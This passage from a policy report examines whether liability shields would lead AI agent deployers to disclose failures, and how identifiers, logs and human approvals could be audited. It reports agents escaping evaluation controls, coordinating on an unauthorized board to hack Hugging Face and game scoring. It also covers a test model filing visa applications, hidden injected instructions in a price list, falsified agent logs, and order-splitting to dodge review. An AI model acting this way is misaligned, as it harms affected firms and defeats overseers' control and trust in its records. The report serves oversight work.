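Lawmakers should therefore keep the baseline liability for deployers that disclose nothing. If a legislature halved every deployer's liability unconditionally, the pump maker's baseline would fall from $20,000 a year to $10,000. Even full immunity for disclosing would then save the company only $10,000 a year, which is no more than it would spend on disclosure.

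The risk of lawsuits can also change who receives a warning. *Why Disclose Privately?* used differences in judges' ideology to measure this risk. When it rose, managers gave more private warnings to stock analysts, especially at companies that published no forecasts and had more to lose by revealing business information. A deployer might similarly warn its largest customers about a faulty agent without telling small suppliers.

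### Warnings about everything

In 2005 the SEC began requiring most public companies to list their main risks in their annual reports. Until then, many had done so only to qualify for the safe harbor. Nelson and Pritchard studied the years 1996 to 2010, comparing 181 companies at high risk of class actions with 112 at low risk.

The safe harbor mainly influenced companies that expected lawsuits. Among the high-risk companies, the median list of risks grew from 265 words in 1996 to 6,602 in 2010. Among the low-risk companies, the median never exceeded 600 words before the SEC's rule. It then rose sharply but usually stayed below half the high-risk median. The low-risk companies resemble the deployer with the safer agent, whose liability was too small for any shield to make disclosure worthwhile.

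Nelson and Pritchard measured boilerplate by counting the three-word sequences that a company's list shared with its list from the previous year, then dividing by the number of distinct sequences across both lists. For example, "Our agent may misread an order" and "Our agent may misread an invoice" each contain four sequences. They share three of the five distinct sequences, so the score is 0.6.

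That is about how similar one year's list was to the next at the median high-risk company, which scored 0.61. The median low-risk company scored 0.77. Lists from two different companies typically scored about 0.01, so companies were clearly reusing their own text. The SEC's rule made low-risk companies rewrite their lists in 2005, but they soon went back to copying as much as before.

Longer lists sometimes contained useful information. When disclosure was voluntary, high-risk companies that wrote more than expected had larger swings in their share prices over the following year, but low-risk companies showed no such relationship. After the rule, the researchers could no longer detect a difference in how informative the two groups' lists were. The rule produced disclosure from companies that the safe harbor had failed to reach.

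The rule may also have made the safe harbor more useful. Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology found that companies that listed their risks only once the rule required it later made more forward-looking statements. They attribute the increase to managers seeing less legal risk in such statements (HKUST 2022). A duty to publish AI agents' known failures could similarly make a shield more attractive to deployers, because they would already have done much of the work.

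Companies still have good reason to list every risk they can think of, because leaving one out may lose them the safe harbor and an unnecessary warning does them almost no harm. SEC Chairman Paul Atkins complained in February 2026 that companies feel compelled to list "nearly every conceivable contingency" in case of lawsuits, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC’s Atkins Looks to Narrow Company Risk Factor Disclosures* (2026).

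The US Chamber of Commerce wants to fix this with another safe harbor, for events that would affect most companies. Norges Bank Investment Management, a large investor, objected that when a risk is common, investors most need to know how exposed each company is and what it plans to do about the risk. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate* describes both positions.

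The RISE Act could produce the same kind of list, because it makes immunity depend on developers disclosing their products' known failure modes. A developer that listed every imaginable failure would be safer in court, but engineers would have a harder time finding the important ones.

### Keeping hospital reports out of court

Investors choose to buy a company's shares, but patients, like the machine shop, may learn only afterwards that something went wrong. Suppose a nurse misreads the setting on an infusion pump and gives a patient ten times the intended dose of a blood thinner. The hospital investigates and finds that this has happened four times before.

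The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets the hospital send its findings to a patient safety organization, which collects reports from many hospitals and looks for patterns. The act gives these reports an evidentiary privilege, so with narrow exceptions the patient can't obtain them or use them in court. The patient can still use the medical chart, which shows the dose. But the four earlier cases, which would be strong evidence of carelessness, may appear only in the hospital's analysis.

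Hospitals and patients have litigated the limits of the privilege. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), Florida's Supreme Court refused to let a hospital use the act to withhold incident records that state law required it to keep. A similar privilege for agents would need to clearly separate the deployer's analysis from the activity log, or deployers could withhold every log by labeling it analysis.

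The inspector general of the US health department found in *Patient Safety Organizations* (2019) that 59 percent of acute-care hospitals in Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, worked with one of these organizations, and nearly all of those hospitals found it valuable. The privilege doesn't explain all of this participation, because the Affordable Care Act also gave larger hospitals a reason to join. Their access to some insurers' networks depended on having a safety program of this kind.

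The privilege also does nothing about errors that staff never report. In *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the inspector general found that hospitals' own systems had recorded only 14 percent of the harm to a sample of Medicare patients in 2008. In most of the missed cases, staff hadn't thought of the event as something to report. The first patient safety organizations were just starting in 2008, so these findings provide little evidence about the act's effect. But a 2025 report from the same office found that hospitals had still missed about half of the harm in a sample from 2018.

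People won't report events they don't recognize as errors, even if they are protected from lawsuits. A purchasing clerk who corrects a wrong quantity before the order goes out may consider it ordinary work. The pump maker would need to tell its clerks that such corrections count as incidents, or have software record them automatically.

### Apologies and offers of payment

Most states also have apology laws, which stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in a malpractice case. Many of these laws protect expressions of sympathy but not admissions of fault. Lawmakers hoped that doctors would talk more openly and that patients would then sue less often.

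McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019) tested the effect of apology laws in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough*, using eight years of claims from a national malpractice insurer, with data covering 90 percent of US doctors in one specialty. Among doctors who didn't regularly perform surgery, the laws increased both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment. They had no substantial effect for surgeons.

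A likely reason is that a patient can learn from an apology about an error that would otherwise have stayed hidden. The patient's lawyer can't quote the apology but can look for other evidence. The study counted claims, not apologies, so it doesn't show whether the laws made doctors more open, but it does show that keeping a statement out of court may not protect the person who made it. If the pump maker told the machine shop that an agent had placed the order, a privilege for that message wouldn't stop the shop from demanding the log.

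By 2003, the University of Michigan's hospitals had fully adopted a different approach. They investigated errors, told patients what had happened, and offered compensation when they concluded the care had been inadequate. When they thought the care had been reasonable, they explained why and defended themselves in court if necessary. The program didn't depend on any new immunity.

*Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) compares the years before and after the program began. New claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits fell from 2.1 to 0.8. The hospitals also resolved claims faster and spent less on compensation and lawyers.

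The program may not have caused all of the improvement. Malpractice claims were falling across Michigan during part of the period, and the study had no comparison hospitals. State law also helped by capping some damages and requiring patients to give about six months' notice before suing, which left time to investigate and make an offer. The university employed the doctors and insured them itself, so it kept any savings. At many other hospitals, an outside insurer might object to a doctor admitting fault.

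Even so, the program shows that an organization without immunity can tell injured people about its mistakes without causing a large increase in lawsuits. Michigan's patients received an explanation and, when the hospital was at fault, money, neither of which an apology law requires.

### What carries over to agent deployers?

Most of the securities studies measure the quantity of disclosure, such as the number of forecasts or words. For agents, quantity would be a poor test of a shield. A deployer could publish 6,000 words of warnings that its agent "may make errors" without helping the machine shop. The shop would benefit much more from a report that the agent twice misread quantities in March because a supplier listed its fittings by the box. A shield for deployers would therefore have to cover facts about the past, which the securities safe harbor leaves out.

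The finding that forecasts stayed accurate probably doesn't apply to AI deployers' disclosures either. Investors can compare an earnings forecast with actual earnings a few months later, but the machine shop would get no routine announcement showing whether an employee reviewed every order above $20,000.

The increase in disclosure that Bourveau and colleagues found is also unlikely to help the shop. It was concentrated at companies whose shares were spread among many institutions. The researchers suggest that shareholders who could no longer rely on lawsuits demanded more information instead. Shareholders can do that because they own the company and managers want them to keep buying its shares. The machine shop could refuse the pump maker's next order, but a pedestrian hit by a van that an agent dispatched has no such influence.

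The Ninth Circuit result seems more likely to apply to deployers. Companies there warned investors partly to avoid lawsuits, and made fewer forecasts when lawsuits became less of a threat. The pump maker also has a reason to put an agent identifier on its purchase orders, which is that suppliers can then question odd ones. It would have less reason to do so if lawmakers reduced its liability whether or not it identified the agent.

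Michigan's approach is the easiest for a deployer to copy because it needs no new law. The pump maker could call the shop, explain what the log shows and offer to pay for the 9,000 fittings. It would have the most reason to do so if it wanted to keep buying from the shop or if the shop was likely to sue anyway. But a hospital's patients often know that something has gone wrong, while a deployer may be the only one who knows that an agent was involved. Without an identifier or a duty to tell the shop, the pump maker could refuse the extra fittings and say nothing about the agent.

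## What has liability protection done for cybersecurity reporting, and now for AI incidents?

A company that describes how hackers got into its systems helps other companies keep them out, but it also gives its own customers evidence for a lawsuit. US lawmakers have tried to address this with a 2015 federal law protecting companies that share information about threats, and with laws in several states protecting companies that were following a security standard when a breach happened. In late 2026 the White House began pressing for similar protection for companies that report AI incidents.

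### What the 2015 act protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" with each other and with the federal government. An indicator is a technical fact that helps people recognize an attack, such as the address of a server that sends malicious software. Suppose somebody hides a line of text in a supplier's online price list, telling any AI agent that reads it to order ten times the quantity. That text would probably count as an indicator. If the pump maker found it and shared it with other manufacturers, the act would protect the pump maker from lawsuits over sharing it.

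Companies want this protection because threat data often includes personal or proprietary information about the people and businesses an attack affected (Defense One, 2026). The act also exempts sharing from antitrust law, exempts shared information from public records requests and limits how regulators can use it, according to a legal update on Mondaq. The legal blog Inside Privacy adds that sharing does not waive a company's legal privileges.

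To qualify for liability protection, a company must be sharing for a cybersecurity purpose and must remove personal information it knows is unrelated to the threat before sharing. If it shares with the government, it generally has to use a Department of Homeland Security channel. The act doesn't require anyone to share.

The protection covers sharing information, but not the underlying security failure. Suppose hackers steal a retailer's customer records because the retailer ignored a software update for a year. If the retailer passes on the address of the hackers' server, its customers can't sue over that message, but they can still sue over the missed update. In the participation condition, the act lowers c, the cost of disclosure, without changing liability for the loss itself. Victims give up very little, and companies can accept this because a server address reveals little about their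 own carelessness compared with a full account of the breach.

The act would not protect the pump maker after the fittings order, because an agent that misreads a quantity by accident is not a cyber threat.

### Did companies share more?

The Department of Homeland Security built a system called Automated Indicator Sharing, which passes indicators between participants' computers. If one bank spots a malicious server, the others can block it within minutes. Many organizations signed up to receive indicators, but the trade publication Nextgov reported in June 2018 that only six organizations outside the federal government were sending any.

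Sharing through the system grew until 2020. The department's inspector general found in *CISA Faces Challenges Sharing Cyber Threat Information as Required by the Cybersecurity Act of 2015* (2024) that the number of indicators then fell by 93 percent by 2022, and the number of participants fell by more than half. One important federal contributor had stopped sending indicators because of security concerns about moving data out of its own system. The inspector general also criticized the agency in charge for having no strategy to recruit and keep contributors. Earlier audits had found that many indicators arrived with too little context to act on.

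The legal protection was the same in 2022 as in 2020, so it can't explain the fall, but it also wasn't enough to prevent it. A company that gets nothing useful back has little reason to contribute, even if contributing is safe.

These figures may understate the act's effect, because the government's count leaves out most of what companies share privately through industry groups, which the act also protects. The number of indicators is also a crude measure. A list of millions of server addresses, many of them out of date, can add far more to the count than a careful description of a new kind of attack, which counts as a handful of indicators.

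### Is the act still in force?

The act was in force on December 8, 2026, and was due to expire three days later. Press accounts have caused some confusion about its status. Stan (2026), in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months*, reported that Congress had let the protections lapse in January but did not mention that Congress had since renewed them.

The act first expired on September 30, 2025. Congress revived it that November and let it expire again at the end of January 2026. It then renewed the act until September 30, 2026, in a spending bill that the president signed on February 3, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). The latest extension came in another spending bill, H.R. 6500, which the president signed on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). The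 draft text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) changes the expiry date from September 30 to December 11, and EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) gives the same new date for the enacted law, Public Law 119-103.

If the act expires again, companies won't lose protection for what they have already shared. The statute, as reproduced in Lexaris' *6 USC 1510*, continues to apply to anything that happened before the expiry date. A company would lack protection only for what it shared during the lapse, and Congress might later protect that retroactively. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes the February renewal as retroactive to the first expiry in 2025.

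A long renewal of the act has support from both parties but is stuck in the Senate. Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). DiMolfetta reported in November, in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026), that banks, utilities and other industries have asked Congress to extend the act through 2035 as part of the annual defense bill.

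The lapses come closest to testing the shield's effect. Industry groups had warned that companies would share much less without it. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information. A year after the first expiry, he told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change", but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organizations that hadn't yet started sharing.

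This is one person's impression, and it mostly concerns companies that had already committed to sharing. They may also have expected Congress to renew the act retroactively. Still, Daniel was well placed to notice if members had stopped sharing. A shield may matter most when a company is deciding whether to build a sharing program and set its legal rules. Once the program is running, the company may continue it through a short gap in protection. If so, an AI shield lasting only 12 months would be badly suited to attracting new reporters.

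### State defenses for firms that follow a standard

Ohio's 2018 Data Protection Act gives companies an affirmative defense to tort claims that poor security caused a data breach. To qualify, a company must have a written security program that reasonably conforms to a recognized standard, such as NIST's cybersecurity framework.

Suppose a chain of dental clinics in Ohio loses 50,000 patient records and the patients sue for negligence. If the chain can prove that it had a suitable cybersecurity program and was following it, the claim fails, even if the patients lost money. The defense doesn't cover claims for breach of contract.

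Other states have copied the idea and changed the terms. Utah passed a similar defense in 2021, and Iowa did so in 2023. Connecticut's 2021 law protects compliant companies only from punitive damages, and Texas passed the same protection in 2025 for businesses with fewer than 250 employees. Tennessee's 2024 law protects companies from class actions over cyber incidents unless they were grossly negligent or worse. It doesn't require them to follow any standard, so it gives them no new reason to improve their security.

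These laws reward written policies and records but do not require companies to publish anything or report incidents to a regulator. Other laws already require companies to notify people whose data is stolen. If a state copied Ohio's law for AI agents, the pump maker would write an oversight policy, keep proof that it followed the policy, and show both to a court after somebody sued. The machine shop would learn about the agent only if a lawsuit reached that stage.

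Little published evidence shows whether the laws improved security. Many breach cases settle, or end because the plaintiffs can't show a concrete injury, before a court decides whether the company met the standard. Companies also follow the same standards to satisfy insurers and large customers, so a researcher would need to compare similar companies in states with and without a defense. Breach notices alone wouldn't be enough for that comparison, because a company with better monitoring may detect and report more breaches.

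Under Utah's version, a company loses the defense if it had actual notice of a threat, failed to act in a reasonable time and suffered a breach as a result. That rule alone would give companies a reason not to look for weaknesses, so the law also provides that a risk assessment done to improve security does not count as actual notice. A shield for agent deployers could similarly protect a review of the agent's logs, but withdraw protection from a company that knew its agent was placing bad orders and let it continue.

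### Why lawyers discourage written reports

Even a company that wants to share the lessons of a breach may not have them in writing. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods found that lawyers often direct the investigation so that its findings qualify for legal privilege. The lawyer, rather than the company, hires the forensic firm and may tell it to leave recommendations out of its report, or not to write one. The lawyer may also limit which of the company's employees can see the results. Insurers, who could use the findings to advise other clients, often don't get them.

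The ruling against Capital One shows why. The bank's lawyers had arranged for the security firm Mandiant to investigate and argued that its report was privileged. The court disagreed because the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons even without a lawsuit. It also considered that the bank had shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. Lawyers could reasonably conclude that sharing a report more widely weakens its protection.

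The 2015 act helps only a little. A company can send a threat indicator to the government without waiving privilege, but the indicator is usually the least informative part of an investigation. Other companies would benefit more from an explanation of why nobody noticed an attack for months.

An evidentiary privilege for AI incident reports should therefore not depend on a lawyer's involvement or on how few people read the report. If it did, the pump maker's lawyer would have good reason to keep the findings from the engineers who configure the company's agent.

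### From the Hugging Face break-in to the December memo

The White House took up liability protection after one company's AI agents broke into another company's systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped the controls meant to isolate them during cybersecurity evaluations. They compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face said an autonomous agent had broken in and reached a limited set of internal datasets and credentials, according to EconoTimes.

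The independent evaluator METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. It found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored.

A liability shield probably wouldn't have revealed this incident any sooner, because Hugging Face had its own evidence of the intrusion. The German wiki incident is a better example of what a shield might reveal, because no affected company was investigating it.

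President Trump formed a task force called the Super Intelligence Force at the end of September. Its leaders first addressed AI companies in mid-October, warning that late notification and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Its first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force planned a system for AI companies to report breaches and other problems, but did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

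A month later, the task force changed its approach. Eastland (2026) reports in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* that, at a White House meeting on November 12, task force officials urged federal agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for the next 12 months and possibly longer. They told the agencies that existing standards for acting on cyber incidents might be discouraging companies from sharing information. Eastland described the policy as aimed at AI companies, while the Reuters account relayed by EconoTimes emphasized banks, energy companies and emergency services that might suffer AI-powered attacks. The two groups need different protection because a bank that reports an attack is usually its victim, while an AI company may be reporting harm that its own agent caused.

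California sued OpenAI four days after that meeting. The Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) that the state calls the Hugging Face attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The European Commission had also been asking OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

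According to Stan's report on the White House's December 7 memo, federal agencies are to spend 12 months encouraging companies to report threats and incidents that the law doesn't require them to disclose. Agencies are also to examine their rules and propose ways to reduce the liability that reporting can bring. A company that reports a weakness still has to fix it. *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진* (정, 2026), a Korean account based on Bloomberg's reporting, adds that the policy is meant to cover individuals as well as companies and to widen the 2015 act's protection.

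### What the memo can and cannot do

A federal agency can usually choose not to penalize a company. It can promise in advance not to seek fines over an incident that the company itself reports, much as the Environmental Protection Agency does in its Audit Policy. It can also accept a correction instead of a penalty. If several agencies might investigate the same incident, a coordinated promise is worth more than a promise from one.

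But no agency can use that power to block someone else's lawsuit. Hugging Face could still sue OpenAI, the machine shop could still sue the pump maker, and state attorneys general could still enforce state law. Lawyers at Barnes & Thornburg made the same point about a different White House memo, which authorized private companies to take part in offensive cyber operations. They wrote that immunity for damage to uninvolved parties would probably need legislation. The December memo also has no effect on the European Commission.

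In an example with invented numbers, an AI company discovers that its agent has copied files from a customer's computers. There is a 20 percent chance that somebody else will find out, in which case the company will pay a $10 million federal fine and $30 million in private and state claims. Silence therefore costs it $8 million on average. If the company reports the incident, federal agencies waive the fine, but the chance of having to pay the other claims rises to 60 percent. Reporting costs $18 million on average, so the company keeps quiet.

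With only $3 million in private and state claims, staying silent would cost the company $2.6 million and reporting would cost $1.8 million, so it would report. The two choices cost the same when those claims reach $5 million, half the federal fine, so federal leniency in this example works only if the claims total less than that. Agencies would therefore probably hear about near misses and small incidents before they heard about another incident like the Hugging Face one.

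People who study AI incidents disagree about how reporting affects the risk of a lawsuit. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a nonprofit, argued that a well-designed system would reduce that risk, because a company that reports incidents and acts on them has evidence that it took care. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, thought that reporting could lead to litigation. Both may be right, but about different reports. If the pump maker reported one wrong quantity and added a spending limit the next day, the record would help it in court, but five reports of the same mistake with no changes would help the machine shop.

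The memo's 12-month period is also a problem because federal agencies generally have five years to seek a civil penalty. If an agency only postpones enforcement for a year, a company that reports in March 2027 could still be fined in 2031, under a different administration. Agencies should put in writing that the protection permanently covers any incident a company reports during the period, as long as the company was honest and fixed the problem.

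Agencies also need to carry out the October threat against companies that hide incidents. If they stopped acting on cyber incidents altogether for a year, a company would get the same benefit whether or not it reported.

Who receives the reports also matters. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024), in *Message Incoming*, proposed a voluntary system at NIST, which sets standards but doesn't enforce them. Companies could hide their identity from everyone except the system's staff. Those that let others see a redacted version of their report would get better access to other companies' reports. This reward takes nothing from victims, and it addresses the weakness of Automated Indicator Sharing, whose participants often got little they could use. The pump maker could use the system to find out whether other companies' agents had misread the same quantity field.

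### What would show that reporting rose?

Agencies need to publish a baseline now, before they change their rules. It should give the number of voluntary reports they received each month in 2026, how many companies sent them, and how many of those companies had never reported before. The total alone isn't enough because a single contributor can make it rise or fall sharply, as the experience with Automated Indicator Sharing shows. The baseline should exclude reports that federal or state law already requires, including those that some states require from the largest AI developers.

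A rise in reports might only reflect a rise in incidents. Bloomberg Government noted that a database run by the OECD, an international policy organization, had recorded almost 50 percent more AI incidents in October 2025 than in April. Croxton and colleagues point out that such databases rely mainly on news coverage and probably miss most incidents. Agencies can still use them as an outside check on the reports they receive.

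Suppose victims, journalists and researchers uncover 40 incidents in 2026, and the companies responsible had already reported ten of them. In 2027 outsiders uncover 80, of which companies had reported 20. The number of reports has doubled, but companies reported a quarter of the known incidents in both years. If they had reported 40 of the 80, the change would be much more impressive. The share reported doesn't account for incidents that nobody outside the companies discovers, so random checks of companies' logs would also be valuable.

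Agencies could make the test stronger by starting at different times. If banking regulators offered leniency in March and energy regulators waited until September, reports from banks should rise first if leniency works. If reports from both sectors rose in March, publicity or a wave of attacks would be a more likely cause. Agencies should also record how serious each incident was and whether anyone used the report to warn others or fix a product, because one report about an agent that had escaped its controls would be worth more than two hundred about blocked phishing emails.

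The timetable may prevent a clear answer by December 2027. If agencies take most of the 12 months to write their rules, companies will have had little time to respond. Congress could also let the 2015 act expire on December 11, four days after the memo's date. Companies would then gain a promise of federal leniency and lose a statutory protection in the same week, making the effects very hard to separate.

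## Can identification, logging and oversight promises be checked?

Suppose the pump maker accepts a shield and promises that an employee will approve every large order its agent places. Outsiders can't check this promise, because it doesn't define a large order or identify the records that would prove an approval. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that outsiders can check a claim about an agent only if it specifies four things in advance: the policy, the actions and dates it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The pump maker could instead promise that, for every order above $20,000 in March, its purchasing system will hold an employee's approval of the supplier, part and quantity, dated before the order went out.

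One unapproved order would disprove that claim, but confirming it requires evidence about every order. If some records are missing, Zhao would call the claim undecidable. In a dispute over a shield, that uncertainty should count against the pump maker, because it is asking for protection and controlled the records. Otherwise, it could protect itself by losing a damaging log.

### Agent identifiers

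*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes how an identifier could work. The company that runs the agent's software issues the identifier. One part is the same for every copy of the system, and the other is unique to each session. The identifier can link to other information, such as the system's documentation, its past incidents, and any other agents it created. The agent sends the identifier with each request.

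In the fittings case, the order might carry the identifier "buyer-4:81207" and the software company's digital signature, which the machine shop's computer could verify. If the order looked wrong, the shop could report the identifier to the software company, which could find the session and the customer behind it.

An attacker could change an identifier on its way to the shop, forge one in another company's name, or attach a genuine one to a different agent. Encrypted connections protect against changes in transit, and signatures protect against forgery. To prevent the third attack, the software has to bind the identifier cryptographically to the order. Even a genuine identifier can link to wrong information. Chan and colleagues note that, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the model's original documentation.

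Someone also has to verify which company is responsible for the agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the registry behind a car's license plate. The company's name need not be public, because a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it when someone needs it for legal action. An ordinary digital key isn't enough, because it doesn't guarantee who operates an agent or that the agent's code is unchanged (*Binding Agent ID*, 2025).

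Standards for identification, logging and oversight are unfinished. In February 2026, NIST published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues). Biometric Update reports that the project would adapt existing login and permission standards so that investigators could trace an action to an agent and then to the person who gave the agent authority (*NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*). The paper drew over 600 formal responses, and NIST was still presenting its next steps in November (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, has a draft called AIMS that ties an agent's credentials to its owner (*AI Identity*, 2026) but creates no legal duties.

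#### Missing identifiers and privacy

The shop can check an identifier it receives, but an order without one looks like an order from a clerk. The pump maker could appear to comply by identifying its agent on the supplier website that an auditor visits, while letting the agent send other orders from an employee's email account. To find orders sent without identifiers, an auditor would have to compare the firm's outgoing orders with its agent's log. People can also lend identifiers, and a firm that runs its own agent has no outside company to issue one.

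A permanent identifier would also create privacy and security problems. Suppliers could use it to follow an agent from site to site, much as advertisers follow people with cookies. An attacker who knew which sites the agent often used could plant malicious instructions there. A new identifier for each session would reduce these risks, but it would make it harder for suppliers to notice that the same agent kept making mistakes.

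The machine shop already knew which company had sent the fittings order. From an identifier, it would have learned only that software had placed the order, not why the quantity was wrong. Tracing the responsible firm would matter more with an anonymous agent, such as one making scam calls.

### Activity logs

A log needs enough detail for someone to reconstruct a particular decision. The table adapts the records in Zhao's examples to the fittings order, and adds what the agent read and what happened next.

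| What to record | In the fittings case | What it helps establish |
|---|---|---|
| Time and a reference number shared with other systems | When the order went out, and its number | Whether two records describe the same order |
| Versions of the model, tools and approval rules | The versions running that day | Whether this was the agent the company had tested |
| Data the agent read | The stock sheet and the supplier's price list | Whether bad data contributed to the error |
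| The action and its exact details | Supplier, part, price and 10,000 units | What the agent did |
| Approval | Who approved which quantity, when, and in which system | Whether a person approved this order |
| Result | The supplier's confirmation | Whether the order reached the supplier |

A company could meet a weak logging standard and still leave out the most important information. Zhao notes that the minimum log in the AIMS draft includes the action an agent requested but not the details that determine the action's effect. The pump maker could therefore record that its agent had submitted a purchase order, but not that the order was for 10,000 fittings.

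#### Altered and incomplete logs

Many proposed logs use a hash chain to expose later changes. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and any change to the data produces a different hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log in which each row contains its own hash and the previous row's hash. If the pump maker changes 10,000 to 1,000 in row 412, the row no longer matches its hash. If it recalculates that hash, the new hash doesn't match the copy stored in row 413.

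The company could recalculate every later row too. An outsider would notice only by comparing the chain with a hash that someone outside the company had saved earlier. The pump maker could send the latest hash to an auditor every night, which would cost little and wouldn't reveal its suppliers' prices. Unless an outsider keeps the hashes, the shop still has to trust the pump maker. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the same point about logs that operators keep within their own systems.

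A hash chain also can't show that an entry was true when the software first wrote it, or that the software recorded everything. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made an agent's software write false records in 28 runs. The software omitted a message in half of the runs and added a fabricated sentence in the other half, and its own hash chain passed verification all 28 times. Records can also be incomplete without any dishonesty. In 19 of 28 ordinary runs, SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, left out tool calls that the model had made. None of the 16 agent frameworks the researchers examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

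The researchers therefore kept a second record outside the agent's software. It captured messages to and from the model, the processes the agent started and the files it changed. In a test with rules fixed in advance, comparing the two records exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The model supplier's own copies of all 708 model calls matched the second record exactly. This is strong evidence that outside records work, although the test covered only coding tasks of up to seven minutes and assumed that the agent's software couldn't tamper with the second record.

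Suppliers already have their own records of purchases. An auditor could collect orders from a random sample of suppliers and check whether each order appears in the pump maker's log. If the log omitted 5 percent of orders, a sample of 59 orders would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing order. If it omitted 1 percent, the auditor would need 299 orders for the same chance.

#### Retention, access and cost

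The design in *aiAuthZ* lets a company erase the contents of old log entries but keep the hashes, so personal data is removed and the chain can still be verified. Erasure could also destroy evidence the shop needs. If the pump maker erased the contents after six months and the shop sued after a year, the log would show that the agent had made a decision, but not what it had read. A shield should require companies to keep the contents for as long as a supplier can sue.

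The shield also has to give someone the right to read the log. The shop needs only the entries about its own order, but an auditor needs all of them to look for omissions. The company would probably spend more on paying people to read the logs and on protecting confidential information than on storage. Dai and colleagues' outside record needed only 1.08 times the space of the records it checked, although their own method of storing it used 2.78 times as much.

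#### What a log can explain

Logs are useful for finding mistakes. In *Hearsay*, three AI models were given an agent's logs and correctly named the fault in 74 to 91 percent of the main runs. With only the finished code, they named it in at most 17 percent. But all three overestimated how much of their evidence came from sources other than the agent's own words.

The pump maker's engineers could make the same error. If the agent wrote "ordering 10,000 because stock is low", that explanation would itself be an output and might not give the real cause. The log might also show that the agent had just read a price list with fittings listed in boxes of ten. The engineers could correct the list, run the agent again several times and see whether the mistake disappeared.

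### Human oversight

The pump maker could name a purchasing manager as its reviewer and produce thousands of approvals without the manager reading a single order. Zhao gives a made-up example of an agent that emails a document to a press address after someone clicks to confirm in its chat window, although the firm's separate permission system has no approval for that email. The click shows only that the agent's software recorded a confirmation under someone's account.

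An approval is better evidence if a system outside the agent's control records it and ties it to the exact supplier, part and quantity. But the record doesn't show that the reviewer understood the order. The company could also technically keep its promise by changing what counts as an order. If employees review every order above $20,000, an agent could avoid review by splitting a $110,000 purchase into six orders, each below that amount.

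#### Better measures

Auditors could start with the share of orders that employees reviewed and the time they spent on each. Suppose the records show 240 approvals in 40 minutes, or ten seconds each, with no rejections. Ten seconds may be enough for a routine reorder, but a reviewer who never takes longer probably isn't comparing quantities with stock levels. If the company knows that auditors measure time, though, reviewers can leave each order open for longer.

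A lack of rejections is also ambiguous, because the agent may be reliable. An auditor could test the reviewer by adding 20 orders with wrong quantities to the queue, blocking those orders from leaving the company, and counting how many the reviewer catches. A reviewer who catches only three provides very little protection.

The auditor should test the stop button in the same way. They could try to stop the agent halfway through a task, without warning, and record how long it takes to stop and whether any queued orders still go out. The test should include any other agents that the agent has created, because they may keep running after it stops.

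#### Do people approve too readily?

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* cautions that regular human oversight doesn't necessarily make an agent more trustworthy, and cites research on people's use of automation going back to the 1990s. *Hearsay* has more recent evidence on how well people spot errors in an agent's records. Twenty people read records, some of which the researchers had altered in one place, with three readers for each record. By majority vote, they flagged only 37 percent of the altered records and 10 percent of the unaltered ones.

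These readers knew they were looking for alterations, so a clerk who expects every order to be correct might do worse. But the researchers had designed the changes to be hard to spot, and an extra zero on a purchase order may be more obvious. The experiment also tested whether people could detect false records, which isn't quite the same as deciding whether to approve an action.

Copyright complaints show what can happen to human review when there is too much to read. Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US law, shields websites that host users' material from liability for copyright infringement if they meet certain conditions, such as removing infringing material after a valid complaint. For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) surveyed and interviewed online services and the copyright owners who send them complaints. One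 service went from fewer than ten complaints a month in about 2009 to over a million removal requests a month by the time of the study.

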